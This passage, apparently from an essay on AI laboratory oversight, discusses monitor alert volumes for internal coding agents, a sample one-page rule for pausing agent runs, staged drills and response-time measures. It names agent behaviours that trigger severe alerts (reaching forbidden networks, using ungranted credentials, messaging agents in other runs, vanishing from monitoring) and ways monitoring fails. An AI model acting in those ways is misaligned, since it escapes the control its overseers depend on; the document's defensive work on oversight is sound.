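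The figures are invented because outsiders can't easily find out a laboratory's real alert volume. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. If that means 20 million, it reviewed over 900,000 a week. To send only 19 false severe pages a week at that volume, a monitor could send one for at most about one session in 50,000. Even a very accurate monitor might therefore send staff more pages than they can check.

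Comparing laboratories would require a shared definition of a severe alert, because an alert that pages staff at one company may only appear in a weekly summary at another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers some precedent for gathering such information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of misalignment risks from agents used inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A later round could ask each company how many severe alerts it had, how many it cleared and how long that took.

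### An example of a written rule

A rule for an AI laboratory's tests could fit on one page:

> An alert is severe if an agent reaches a network it should not reach, uses credentials nobody gave it, exchanges messages with an agent in a separate run, or disappears from monitoring. Anyone may also declare a severe alert. If the agent is acting on an outside system, the engineer who is paged must pause the run immediately. Otherwise, the engineer has 30 minutes from the page to show that the activity did not happen or that the test plan allows it. If they can't, they must pause the run without waiting for an automatic stop. If nobody has recorded a decision after 30 minutes, the system will stop the run, and if it fails to, the second on-call engineer must stop it. Any on-call engineer may stop a run, but only the safety lead and a reviewer from outside the project, acting together, may restart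 it. Anyone whose manager tells them to ignore a severe alert must call the safety lead.

The rule deliberately doesn't define misalignment, because an engineer may not be able to recognise it in half an hour. The rule will also stop some legitimate work. A laboratory that finds the second paragraph too strict can change the test plan to permit more before the test starts, which is safer than arguing about it while the agents are running.

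### Drills and measures

OpenAI plans to use automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. These probes can reveal that a monitor has missed a forbidden connection, but not whether the person on call will wake up, find the right run and stop it. To test the human response, a laboratory has to stage a realistic alert, preferably without warning the people on duty, and have them actually pause a harmless run.

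Some drills should make part of the procedure fail. The organiser might disable the automatic stop, as happened by accident on 20 September, or arrange for the first engineer not to answer. In another drill, a manager could ask the engineer to let the run finish because a deadline is close. An engineer who knows it is a drill will probably be braver than usual, so refusing the manager is weaker evidence of what they would do in a real incident than giving in.

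A few successful drills are weak evidence that an escalation rule works, just as the shuttle's safe flights after losing foam did not show that foam loss was safe. An organisation would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, which would take more than two years of monthly drills. Looking for the causes of small delays in each drill is quicker than waiting for a reliable pass rate.

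Real alerts supply more data if the laboratory records the time of each step. For 20 September, the six intervals used earlier, from onset to notification, would have shown that detection was fast but the stop was slow. An average can hide the dangerous cases, so the laboratory should also report the slowest one in ten.

It is harder to count the times when someone should have escalated but didn't. A hospital can find them by checking patients' charts, including those of patients who recovered, for readings that met the criteria but led to no call. A laboratory can search its logs for activity that met a trigger and check whether anyone escalated it. The search has to include runs that ended harmlessly.

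Organisations can learn from decisions they later reversed. A needless pause may mean that a trigger is too broad. Wrongly clearing a real alert is more serious, and the mistake usually goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. In the first illustrative week, staff cleared about 13 alerts, few enough for another team to recheck them all without knowing what the first team had decided. Checking only a random sample of 50 alerts a year would probably miss all of the two or three real ones that a careful team had wrongly cleared.
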